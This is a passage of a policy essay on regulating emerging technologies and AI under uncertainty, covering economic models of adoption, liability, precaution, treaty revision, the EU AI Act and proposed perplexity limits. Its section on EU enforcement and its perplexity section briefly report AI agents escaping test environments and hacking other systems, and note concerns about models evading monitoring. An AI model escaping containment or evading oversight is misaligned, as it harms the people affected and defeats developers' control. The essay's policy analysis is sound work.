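The economist Joshua Gans (2024) reverses that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, a government chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy using it, so without any adoption the harm can't be discovered in that period.

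Suppose that AI brings benefits of 100 in each of two periods and, if harmful, damage of 700 in each, and that the second period counts for 95 per cent as much as the first. If the government could learn nothing, it should reject AI whenever the risk of harm was above 14 per cent. But if full adoption would reveal whether AI was harmful, and the government could then withdraw it, the government should accept a risk of almost 25 per cent. At risks above 14 per cent it would expect a loss in the first period, but it would accept that loss to learn whether to keep AI in the second.

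If the government cannot withdraw AI, the result depends on what it would have done without the prospect of learning. An optimistic government that would have adopted AI everywhere has a reason to keep it out of part of the economy. A pessimistic government that would have rejected AI may have a reason to adopt it on a limited scale. Gans compares these cases with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers can discover the harm without anyone adopting the technology.

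| How people learn of the harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

A pessimist's limited start can still be large. If the benefits and damage are the same as before, the technology is irreversible and the risk is 15 per cent, the best first step is to adopt AI in about 47 per cent of the economy. The share is this high because Gans ties the chance of discovering harm closely to the scale of use. A trial on 5 per cent of the economy would miss the harm 95 times out of 100, whereas in the earlier example a trial of that size always revealed the truth. For a real technology, a regulator would have to ask how many users it takes to reveal a harm. A common side effect of a drug might appear among a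 few hundred patients, but damage to democratic debate might not be visible until half the country uses a product.

Gans accepts that testing before release works well for drugs and building materials, but thinks it works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A laboratory test might show that generative AI makes students' work harder to assess, but not how schools and students would adapt over several years. He mostly has familiar harms in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. His argument for speed is much weaker for a harm that could kill everyone.

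Neither model is right about every technology. Researchers can study whether an AI system would help someone make a virus without releasing the system, so Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay fits that danger fairly well, provided that they do the research during the delay. Gans's model fits effects on work, education and politics better. A government could reasonably restrict some capabilities of an AI system while encouraging people to use the rest.

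### Liability, taxes and bans

Governments can also let people use a technology and make them pay for any damage it causes. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares this approach with taxes and bans. Gans imagines two competing designs for a technology, either of which may turn out to be harmful. If a design is harmful, the harm outweighs its benefits after scientists have improved it once, but not after they have improved it twice.

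A ban on further research does worst in this model, because firms can keep using the harmful version they already have. A ban on use prevents that but also blocks any later version good enough to justify its harm. A tax equal to the harm allows the improved version and keeps out the poor one. Liability does best because it makes firms consider even harm that nobody has proved, while Gans assumes that a regulator can tax only proven harm. Society may even gain from more research into the harmful design, which could raise its benefits above its damage.

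Some history supports Gans. Governments moved industry away from leaded petrol and CFCs after the harms became clear. But he also describes how the early lead of petrol cars and light-water nuclear reactors made it hard to switch to the alternatives. Bans move up his ranking if the harm is so great that no improvement could make up for it. Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the damage exceeds what a company can pay, and it does not deter someone who does not expect to live to face trial.

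Liability has another weakness if developers and regulators disagree about the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. A developer who believes its product is harmless expects to pay no damages, so the threat of damages does not change its behaviour. A tax paid in advance could correct for the developer's optimism, but only if the regulator knew how optimistic it was. Developers would pretend to be more worried than they are, because pessimists would pay less tax.

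Guerreiro and his co-authors propose a procedure in two stages instead:

1. The regulator decides whether to allow full release at once or require a trial with a limited number of users.
2. After seeing the results of any trial, it approves wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

A regulator can set the size of a trial without knowing what the developer believes, by comparing the value of what it might learn with the expected harm from each extra user. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations, and Guerreiro et al. see this as a trial of this sort. But Anthropic decided who could take part and what would happen next, so the example shows that limited release is practical, not that a regulator can impose it.

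The two-stage procedure works because the regulator can reverse the first release. When it cannot, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best policy is to allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. They reach this result by giving the future no weight, which also removes any reason to learn. Gans's pessimistic government, which does care about the future, may still want a limited start. Neither approach helps much with a product that could do all its damage during the trial.

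Someone also has to look for the harm. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) study a firm that can spend part of its budget investigating the harms of its own product, which lowers its chance of inventing the product. The regulator can investigate only once the product is on sale. They find that rules which make the regulator behave efficiently leave the firm with no reason to investigate. If the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products of unknown safety, so a firm that reports a problem gains nothing and is fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products, and a firm that discloses the harm avoids the ban but loses all its profit to the fine.

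To get firms to investigate, a government would have to accept some inefficiency, for instance by capping fines for serious harms. Figueroa and his co-authors do not think this is always worth doing. They would leave most of the investigation to regulators in aerospace, where assessing harm is well established, and to firms in the case of digital platforms, which officials often struggle to understand.

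Regulators have tried sandboxes, but the results provide little evidence about these models. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2015, and more than 50 others have adopted the approach. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds that there is still little evidence on whether they are good policy. They seem to help the companies that take part, but nobody has shown that they improve regulation or benefit anyone else. Real sandboxes also usually offer firms looser rules and official guidance, whereas those in the economic models limit what firms may do. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI, and the European Commission was still settling the details in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

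### A limit that works whatever the developer learns

A developer may learn things that the regulator never sees. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) model a regulator that does not know what the developer will discover, if anything, or how soon. Research in their model is irreversible, because people who have learnt to build a bomb, for example, will always know how. The developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator would on the same evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome.

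Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule charges a developer a fixed fee for starting risky research and nothing more up to a set limit, where the research must stop. Because there are no further charges, a developer who discovers a danger early will stop for that reason, and the tax won't make it stop for any other. The mandatory stop protects against what they call weak optimism, where the developer is confident enough to continue but an equally confident regulator would not.

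Suppose, for example, that the developer's profit from a safe technology and its loss from a dangerous one are equal and grow in proportion to the project's scale. If the developer is 51 per cent sure the technology is safe, it expects to gain at any scale and will keep expanding. But if society's loss from a dangerous technology grows with the square of the scale, the expected damage soon outweighs any benefit, and without a limit on scale the outcome can be arbitrarily bad.

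This sort of confidence is easy to acquire when disasters are sudden and rare. Each year without an engineered pandemic or a financial crash is evidence of safety, though perhaps not very strong evidence. The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model becomes more optimistic in this way.

The limit also stops developers who have excellent evidence that their technology is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, in the worst case, the regulator cannot design a scheme that lets those developers proceed and holds back the weakly optimistic ones. The regulator can move the limit as it learns more, but should do so only when its own view of the risk changes. Expertise inside government is therefore valuable, because a regulator that relies on reassurance from the industry has no good basis for raising the limit.

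In a later version of the paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025) add that only a movable limit offers these guarantees without requiring the government to bind itself in advance. Koh (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, extends the approach to technologies that people learn about both by using them and by waiting. The best rule is then for the regulator to cap how fast the technology can grow in a given period and adjust that cap over time.

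For AI, the limit could apply to compute, the computing power used to train or run a system. In the 2024 version, the right limit depends on the regulator's initial estimate of the risk and on how much it thinks is at stake. The rule therefore works even when the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, but a regulator that starts out badly wrong about the danger will set a bad limit.

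### Precaution or resilience

The precautionary principle is an older and less mathematical answer to the same problem. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. They can act without proof, but they need not ban everything that might be dangerous. Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on innovators, who must show that a product is safe before they can sell it.

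Precaution has a mixed record. Figueroa and colleagues credit it with keeping thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, off the American market, and with the 1987 treaty on CFCs, though scientists had already reported the ozone hole by then. As counterexamples, they cite the American ban on cyclamate sweeteners and bans on genetically modified organisms, because countries that allowed these products found little evidence of harm. In their model, regulators should have the power to ban a product without proof when the expected harm is very large, but not when it is moderate. They assume that regulators care more about consumers than about firms' profits and would ban too much without this limit.

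The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case against precaution in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He contrasted anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with unpredicted dangers and recover from them. He argued that people discover what is safe largely through trial and error, so a society that allows only trials already proven safe will learn very little.

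Wildavsky thought that blocking a technology to avoid a small danger can leave people less safe overall, because many technologies have benefits that people cannot get without the risks. His example was jogging, which raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over a lifetime. He also argued that most predicted dangers never arrive, so money spent guarding against each of them would do more good if it went into general wealth, knowledge and emergency services, which help with whatever does happen. He accepted that guarding against dangers in advance makes sense when people understand them well and can predict them.

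Regulation can also cause harm. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) describes regulation, like technology, as reducing some risks and creating others. Banning a new medicine, for example, protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease. If uncertainty about harm were enough to rule out an action, it would often rule out a ban too.

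The main objection to Wildavsky's case for resilience is that people must survive a disaster to recover from it. Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity cannot handle the risk of extinction by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Wildavsky's advice, like that of Collingridge and Popper, suits mistakes that people can correct, such as a faulty bridge or a drug with side effects.

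That objection is sound, but it applies only to technologies that could really cause extinction, and people can imagine almost any technology doing so. If an imagined scenario were enough to justify a ban, governments might also block the vaccines or detection systems that would save people from another catastrophe. A specific mechanism is a much better reason for advance restriction than a general worry about the unknown. For recoverable harms, Wildavsky is usually right, and governments would do better to improve their ability to notice and repair problems.

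### Rival states and imperfect enforcement

These models mostly concern a single government whose rules everyone obeys. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner controls adoption across the whole economy, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit works like an infinite tax that nobody can evade. Gans leaves international coordination to later research. Guerreiro and colleagues analyse one country, though they say cooperation is essential when harm crosses borders.

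A rival can remove a government's reason to wait, even if the technology is no safer than before. In the original example, suppose that another state will adopt the technology now whatever happens, and that any harm will spread everywhere in full. The government then faces the same expected loss of 60 whether or not it waits. Waiting a year and learning the truth is worth 25.5, less than the 30 from immediate adoption.

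*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models how to pace AI when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. It includes some of this pressure as a fixed limit on how long developers can delay, while models of races between states also let the rival react. The paper also assumes that developers must produce safety knowledge using compute they could otherwise spend on more powerful systems, so in the model a pause is valuable only if someone uses it for safety research.

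Restraint can be worthwhile even without perfect compliance. If there is an even chance that somebody will break the one-year hold on the technology and cause the full harm, waiting is worth 55.5, well above 30. On these numbers, the hold is worth having unless the chance of a breach exceeds about 92 per cent. But this calculation covers only one year, and a hold with an even chance of surviving each year would have only about one chance in a thousand of lasting for ten.

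## Do rules have to name the harm in advance?

A government has to write a rule whether it holds a technology back, tries it out or lets it spread. Step 3 of the sceptical argument, that advance rules will miss the harms that matter, holds only if every rule has to target a harm its drafters had in mind, and many rules don't. Drafters can choose among several approaches, each of which requires them to foresee something different. They can ban listed items, ban a purpose, or make whoever causes damage pay for it. They can also write a trigger rule, which takes effect only when a measured threshold is crossed, or plan how to revise the rules later.

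| Type of rule | What the drafters must foresee | Example | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of banned items | The particular items | Schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention | Somebody makes an item that is not on the list |
| Ban by purpose | What people might try to do | Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody can prove what a laboratory is for |
| Liability after harm | Who should pay | Space Liability Convention | The damage is more than anyone can pay for |
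| Trigger rule | A measurable sign that comes before the danger | Proposed limits on AI perplexity | The measurement stops tracking the danger |
| Planned revision | Who will review the evidence, and how they will decide | Montreal Protocol | Revision comes too late, or weakens the rule |

### Lists and purposes

A list is easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to identify the item, but it depends heavily on foresight. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and open to inspection. None included the Novichoks, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. One of those chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed the programme by 1992, but in 2013 the treaty's scientific advisers wrote that they had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed. Five years later,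 attackers used one to poison a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. States added the Novichoks to the schedules in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, almost 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure.

Novichok weapons were illegal even though the convention's schedules did not list them, because its main ban covers every toxic chemical except those meant for permitted purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion. The gap in the schedules did weaken inspection.

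The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, relies on the general-purpose criterion and has no list of banned agents. Article I covers all biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin or method of production, if a state holds them in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The drafters finished a year before scientists first used bacteria to copy spliced genes. They could not have foreseen gene editing or viruses built from synthetic DNA, but the ban covers weapons made with either, as states have confirmed at their periodic review conferences. The drafters only had to foresee that somebody might want to use the already old idea of disease as a weapon.

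Purpose is hard to prove. A few grams of anthrax may be justified for testing a vaccine, while several tonnes are not, but many cases fall in between. In 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. American officials considered the work defensive, but some arms-control experts thought it broke the convention. The convention has no inspectors who could settle such a dispute, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale.

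A ban based on purpose can therefore cover unforeseen means, but not unintended effects. The inventors of CFCs wanted a safe refrigerant, so a ban on hostile purposes would not have stopped them. Nor would it cover an AI system that does damage its developer never wanted.

Chesterman reports that Maas, in a book on AI governance, is sceptical of banning AI techniques because they have both civilian and military uses or do not correspond to any identifiable harm. Bans on particular uses have a better record, and one on AI in nuclear command and control seems to be gaining support, but their drafters still have to specify what they want to prevent. Maas proposes a middle course of regulating capabilities. A rule about systems that can break into computer networks, for example, would apply however developers built them and whatever they intended, although somebody would first have to recognise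 that capability as dangerous.

### Paying for harm afterwards

Under a liability rule, nobody has to describe the harm until it has happened. A 1972 convention requires a state that launches a space object to pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if the state was not careless. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a wide area. The convention does not mention reactors, but Canada could still claim under it. Canada asked for about C$6 million, less than half of what the search and clean-up had cost, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million.

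That is a modest success for a rule written six years before the crash. Three years after the crash, Canada recovered roughly a fifth of its costs from a state it could easily identify and that could pay. Those responsible for an engineered pandemic might not be a state, might be hard to identify, and might be unable to pay.

Legislators sometimes deliberately restore foreseeability as a limit on liability. Under the European Union's 1985 directive on defective products, a producer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. The directive's replacement, which covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, keeps this defence, though member states have some freedom to remove it. The defence spares companies from insuring against unknown risks, but it may leave victims of unforeseeable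 harm with nothing.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, is the best-known international example of planned revision. Governments signed it before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Its first targets were modest. It covered five CFCs and three halons, gases used in fire extinguishers, and required rich countries to halve their use of the CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

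The negotiators expected to have to change these targets. They arranged for panels of experts to assess the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years, and they gave governments two ways to act on the results:

- **Adjustment.** Governments can tighten the controls on a substance that the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds vote is enough. The decision normally takes effect six months after official notice and binds every party, including any that voted against it. No national parliament has to ratify it.
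- **Amendment.** To control a new substance, governments have to amend the treaty. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

In 1990 governments replaced the plan to halve the original CFCs with one to end their production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Within about five years of signing the treaty, they had gone from a partial cut to a near-total ban, based on scientific work that had mostly not been done when they signed.

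Amending the treaty has been much slower. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the treaty in 2009. Governments agreed to do so in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. The amendment took effect in January 2019, and the United States ratified it only in 2022.

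The negotiators made it easy to correct mistakes about how far and how fast to cut, which they expected, but harder to correct mistakes about which substances to control. Making it harder to change the list protected national consent, which is probably one reason so many states were willing to join. But it also requires the slow procedure, amendment, where foresight is weakest. HFCs were at least chemically similar to the gases already on the list. A treaty on a technology that changes its basic methods every few years would need amendments far more often.

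### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act combines four of the five types of rule and leaves liability to other laws. Its drafters failed to foresee some developments, but the Act has also already been corrected in ways they planned.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission publishes its draft |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text with rules for general-purpose models |
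| August 2024 | The Act comes into force |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of general-purpose models |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes changes in the Digital Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus comes into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Postponed duties for high-risk systems begin |

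The 2021 draft sorted AI systems by the purpose their makers intended. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed heavier duties on systems for listed purposes such as recruitment and policing. A large language model can write a poem or screen a job application, so it has no single intended purpose and did not fit the scheme. Legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models while still negotiating the rest, an effort Chesterman describes as hurried. They had not foreseen even the kind of product people would be using by the time the law applied.

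Legislators used training compute to pick out the most dangerous models in the new category. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Legislators only had to assume that models trained with more compute would be more dangerous, without deciding whether a model might help someone make a virus or attack a power grid.

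That assumption soon became less reliable. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that frontier AI laws largely assumed that stronger models would come from more pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, many of them far fewer. They included models that advanced the state of the art, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁶, such as the one California adopted in 2025, could therefore miss some of the strongest models in the world. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may still cover them.

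The drafters planned for the threshold to go out of date. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within a few months. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk and, within limits, add new uses to the high-risk list. But it can't ban a new practice by itself, so the Act's numbers are easier to revise than its scope, as in the Montreal Protocol. To outlaw AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, the EU had to amend the Act, and the ban began to apply only in December 2026.

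The Digital Omnibus, the package containing that amendment, also loosened the Act, which shows that making a law easy to revise also lets legislators weaken it. It delayed the main duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). One reason was that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. Legislators had misjudged how long those standards would take to write, a mistake that had little to do with predicting AI. Politics also played a part. The Regulatory Review describes how campaigners, who had seen the Act as an imperfect victory, warned that changing it under American pressure could expose Europeans to serious risks.

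The most serious gap is in the oversight of models before they go on sale. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first big challenge for the Commission involves AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In October, The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*). It also reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

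Each side can find support in the Act's text. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the agents to escape. But developers of the most capable models must deal with risks from the models' "development" as well as from their sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before sale were exempt.

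The exemption makes sense for most products, since a faulty toaster can't hurt the public until it leaves the factory. It fits AI less well, because a model can act on the outside world while its developer is still testing it. Developers also hold back their strongest models for some time before release. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic's published figures included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which was well ahead of the best model on sale. The Commission could change the compute threshold, but that would not settle whether the Act covers such models.

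*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 29 European specialists, conducted in two rounds in mid-2024. They broadly agreed that whether AI law stayed useful would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its technical details or scope. The postponed duties support this view, since a duty protects nobody until it takes effect. But good enforcement cannot make up for a law that does not apply, and the survey took place before anyone had to decide whether an escaped agent counted as research. Also, only two of the 22 people in the first round worked in industry.

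### A ban that covers too much

Legislators can avoid gaps by writing broadly, but they may then outlaw things they don't want to stop. Chesterman's example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American computer-crime law from the 1980s. On a literal reading, people could go to prison for sharing a password with a spouse or visiting non-work websites on an office computer. The Supreme Court didn't narrow the law until 2021.

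The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, raises the same problem for AI. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. A ban that applied only once such a system existed might come too late, so the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026) that this provision would make existing AI illegal.

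It is hard to ban a trait that warns of danger without also banning some harmless systems. A trait is useful as a warning only if it appears before the danger does, so it will also appear in systems that never become dangerous. Suppose that 2 out of every 100 new systems would lead to superintelligence, and that a certain trait appears in both of them and in a tenth of the others. Banning the trait would stop the 2 dangerous systems and about 10 harmless ones. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will gladly accept that loss, but someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible will think the ban only destroys useful products.

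A narrower list would reduce this drawback but require more foresight about how superintelligence might arise. In November Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban has the advantage of naming a specific mechanism, but developers already use AI for much of the work of building its successors, so legislators would have to decide how much help from AI is too much.

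### A limit on perplexity

A trigger rule can postpone that decision, because its restrictions begin only when a measurement reaches a set level. The most prominent proposal came from OpenAI in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Pachocki, suggested that AI developers agree on "common limits" on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed them until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

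The logarithm of perplexity is the same thing as the pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

N is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words the model splits the text into, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

Pachocki expects models to gain new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, and admits he does not know what they will be. His example of a milestone for lifting the limit, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. This rule deliberately does not name the harm. Its drafters would need to know only that something important is likely to change near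 a certain score, and that they could not yet supervise the result.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They say limits on superintelligence are necessary to preserve human control, although they also want to keep building smarter AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains the proposal's two principles. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before passing one. Altman and Brockman argue that the limits have to be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. They say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped, and that this put it at a real competitive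 disadvantage.

Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. There could also be very little time to act. At the pace of improvement that Cotra and Denain calculated for the period before February 2026, OpenAI's models would take about 11 months to cross the range from 0.70 to 0.68, but at the pace since then they would take about seven weeks. A body that reviewed the limit once a year could easily miss the whole range.

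*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, sets out three objections that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made in reply on 4 December. The first is that loss does not reflect the later training known as reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

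Kaplan also thinks that developers could evade the limit very easily, by adjusting training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Third, he argues that the limit could increase the danger, because developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he believes is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training exercises contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the wait to find better training methods and apply them as soon as the limit rose.

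Comparing models from different companies is harder still. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with log probabilities that add up to −140. If the first divides the passage into 200 tokens and the second into 250, the first scores 0.70 and the second 0.56, so only the second seems to have gone far past the limit. Developers can fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to use the same text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

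These are strong objections to using loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Mowshowitz accepts the problems but still considers perplexity useful, at first mainly for tracking one company's models over time. He quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Kaplan would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica would give AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring at least as much attention as ordinary performance measures. These measures are more closely related to the danger than loss is, but they are harder to measure and make it easier to dispute whether a model has exceeded a limit.

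Any threshold will probably need revising. Maas's *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'* highlights a footnote on how the United States defined a supercomputer. Officials revised the definition six times, from 195 million theoretical operations a second in 1991 to 85,000 million in 2001, a more than 400-fold increase. Without those revisions, a rule meant for supercomputers would soon have applied to ordinary desktop machines. A compute threshold for dangerous AI might have to fall instead, because developers keep getting the same ability from less compute.

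### Adaptive regulation as the default

If thresholds and lists are certain to need changes, it makes sense to plan for those changes from the start. A September 2026 paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies. It bases this on four features that such technologies often share. Regulators know little about them at first, the technologies keep changing, their effects may be extremely good or bad, and people may evade or oppose the rules.

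Adaptive regulation mainly addresses the first two features. Regulators can review a rule after it has been in use for a while, or update it on a fixed schedule. For extreme outcomes, the paper instead recommends that regulators first specify the outcome they fear and then use scenarios to imagine how it might come about, before there is any sign of it. For reactions to the rules, it suggests preparing to cope with harm as well as trying to prevent it.

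So even committed supporters of adaptive regulation want someone to name the worst harms in advance. Step 3 of the sceptical argument is wrong about most harms, which regulators can discover and correct, but it is persuasive about irreversible harms that nobody has imagined.

Maas applies the case for adaptation to international institutions as well as to rules. The abstract of his book, Institute for Law & AI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, warns that many approaches will be too static unless they adapt to three kinds of change: changes in AI's uses and effects, changes AI makes to international law, and changes in the politics of the institutions involved. Some of the necessary changes are small. Chesterman mentions that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and that many countries make it a crime to leave a car unattended. Legislators can allow for autonomous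 ships and cars by amending a few such provisions.

Maas declines to say which values or goals AI governance should serve, because they may change over time. Chesterman thinks this leaves out what matters most, a set of red lines against AI that people cannot control or contain. Both have a point. Flexible rules are most useful for methods and numerical limits, provided that the purpose stays fixed. It would make no sense for a treaty to fix the amount of compute allowed for the next 30 years, but a treaty that left open whether to prevent uncontrollable AI would have little value.

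Others would rely less on formal law. In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, Thierer sees soft law (informal, collaborative arrangements that participants can keep adjusting) as filling the gap left by a slow US Congress and overwhelmed agencies. Altman and Brockman's limits would begin as soft law, so companies could change them within days if a measurement proved misleading. But a company could abandon them just as quickly, because no law would require it to comply.

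### Revision when many states must agree

The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act and about eight months to pass the Digital Omnibus, which amends it. This suggests that rules can be revised faster than they are first passed, but the EU has a parliament, a court and a commission that can propose changes, while the states in a worldwide treaty usually have no such shared institutions.

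Treaties on safety at sea show how much the amendment procedure matters. Under the 1960 version of the main treaty, two-thirds of the member states had to accept each amendment for it to take effect. Governments adopted six sets of amendments, but none came into force, because too few states got round to accepting them. Under the 1974 version, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the states or from states with at least half of the world's merchant shipping. Governments have revised the treaty regularly since.

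This procedure, known as tacit acceptance, keeps inattentive governments from holding up a rule, but it does not overcome opposition. Most governments want ships to be safe and have little to gain by blocking a rule on lifeboats. A government that believes a new limit on AI would take away its lead over a rival will notice and object. Adjustment by majority vote, as in the Montreal Protocol, can formally overrule such a government, but it may refuse to join if it expects to lose important votes.

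Even the better procedures would be slow for AI. If a treaty copied the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, with one meeting a year and six months' notice, a tighter rule for a danger that appeared just after a meeting would take effect about 18 months later. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold in those 18 months. If states needed an amendment instead, and took as long as they did over HFCs, the amendment would take effect almost ten years after it was first proposed.

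States could revise rules faster by letting a technical body move a threshold within agreed bounds, much as the EU lets the Commission change its compute threshold. They would have to trust that body with decisions that affect their economies and armed forces. Chesterman doubts that they are ready to, since major changes to international institutions have usually followed a crisis, and governments discussing AI at the United Nations in 2024 did not want ambitious new institutions. Maas replies that governance does not have to be a single worldwide treaty, and that political conditions for controlling technology have often shifted suddenly. A small group of states could revise its rules faster, but they would not bind anyone outside the group.

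Drafters can also choose which rule applies while negotiations continue. Under most treaties, anything not yet restricted remains legal, so delay lets development continue. Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, the limit would stay in place until developers showed they had adequate safeguards. Slow negotiations would then postpone the benefits of AI instead of exposing people to its risks. Governments that wanted those benefits would have a reason to hurry, but they would also have a strong reason not to accept the limit in the first place.

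## What would it take to stop a new idea?

Trials, damages and planned revision all depend on people still being able to correct a mistake. If a technology could devastate civilisation the first time somebody misused it, people would have to stop it before anyone tried it. Step 4 of the sceptical argument is that this would need near-total control worldwide. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), but he saw it as a reason to consider such control, whereas the sceptic uses it to argue that governance is hopeless.

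### The urn of inventions

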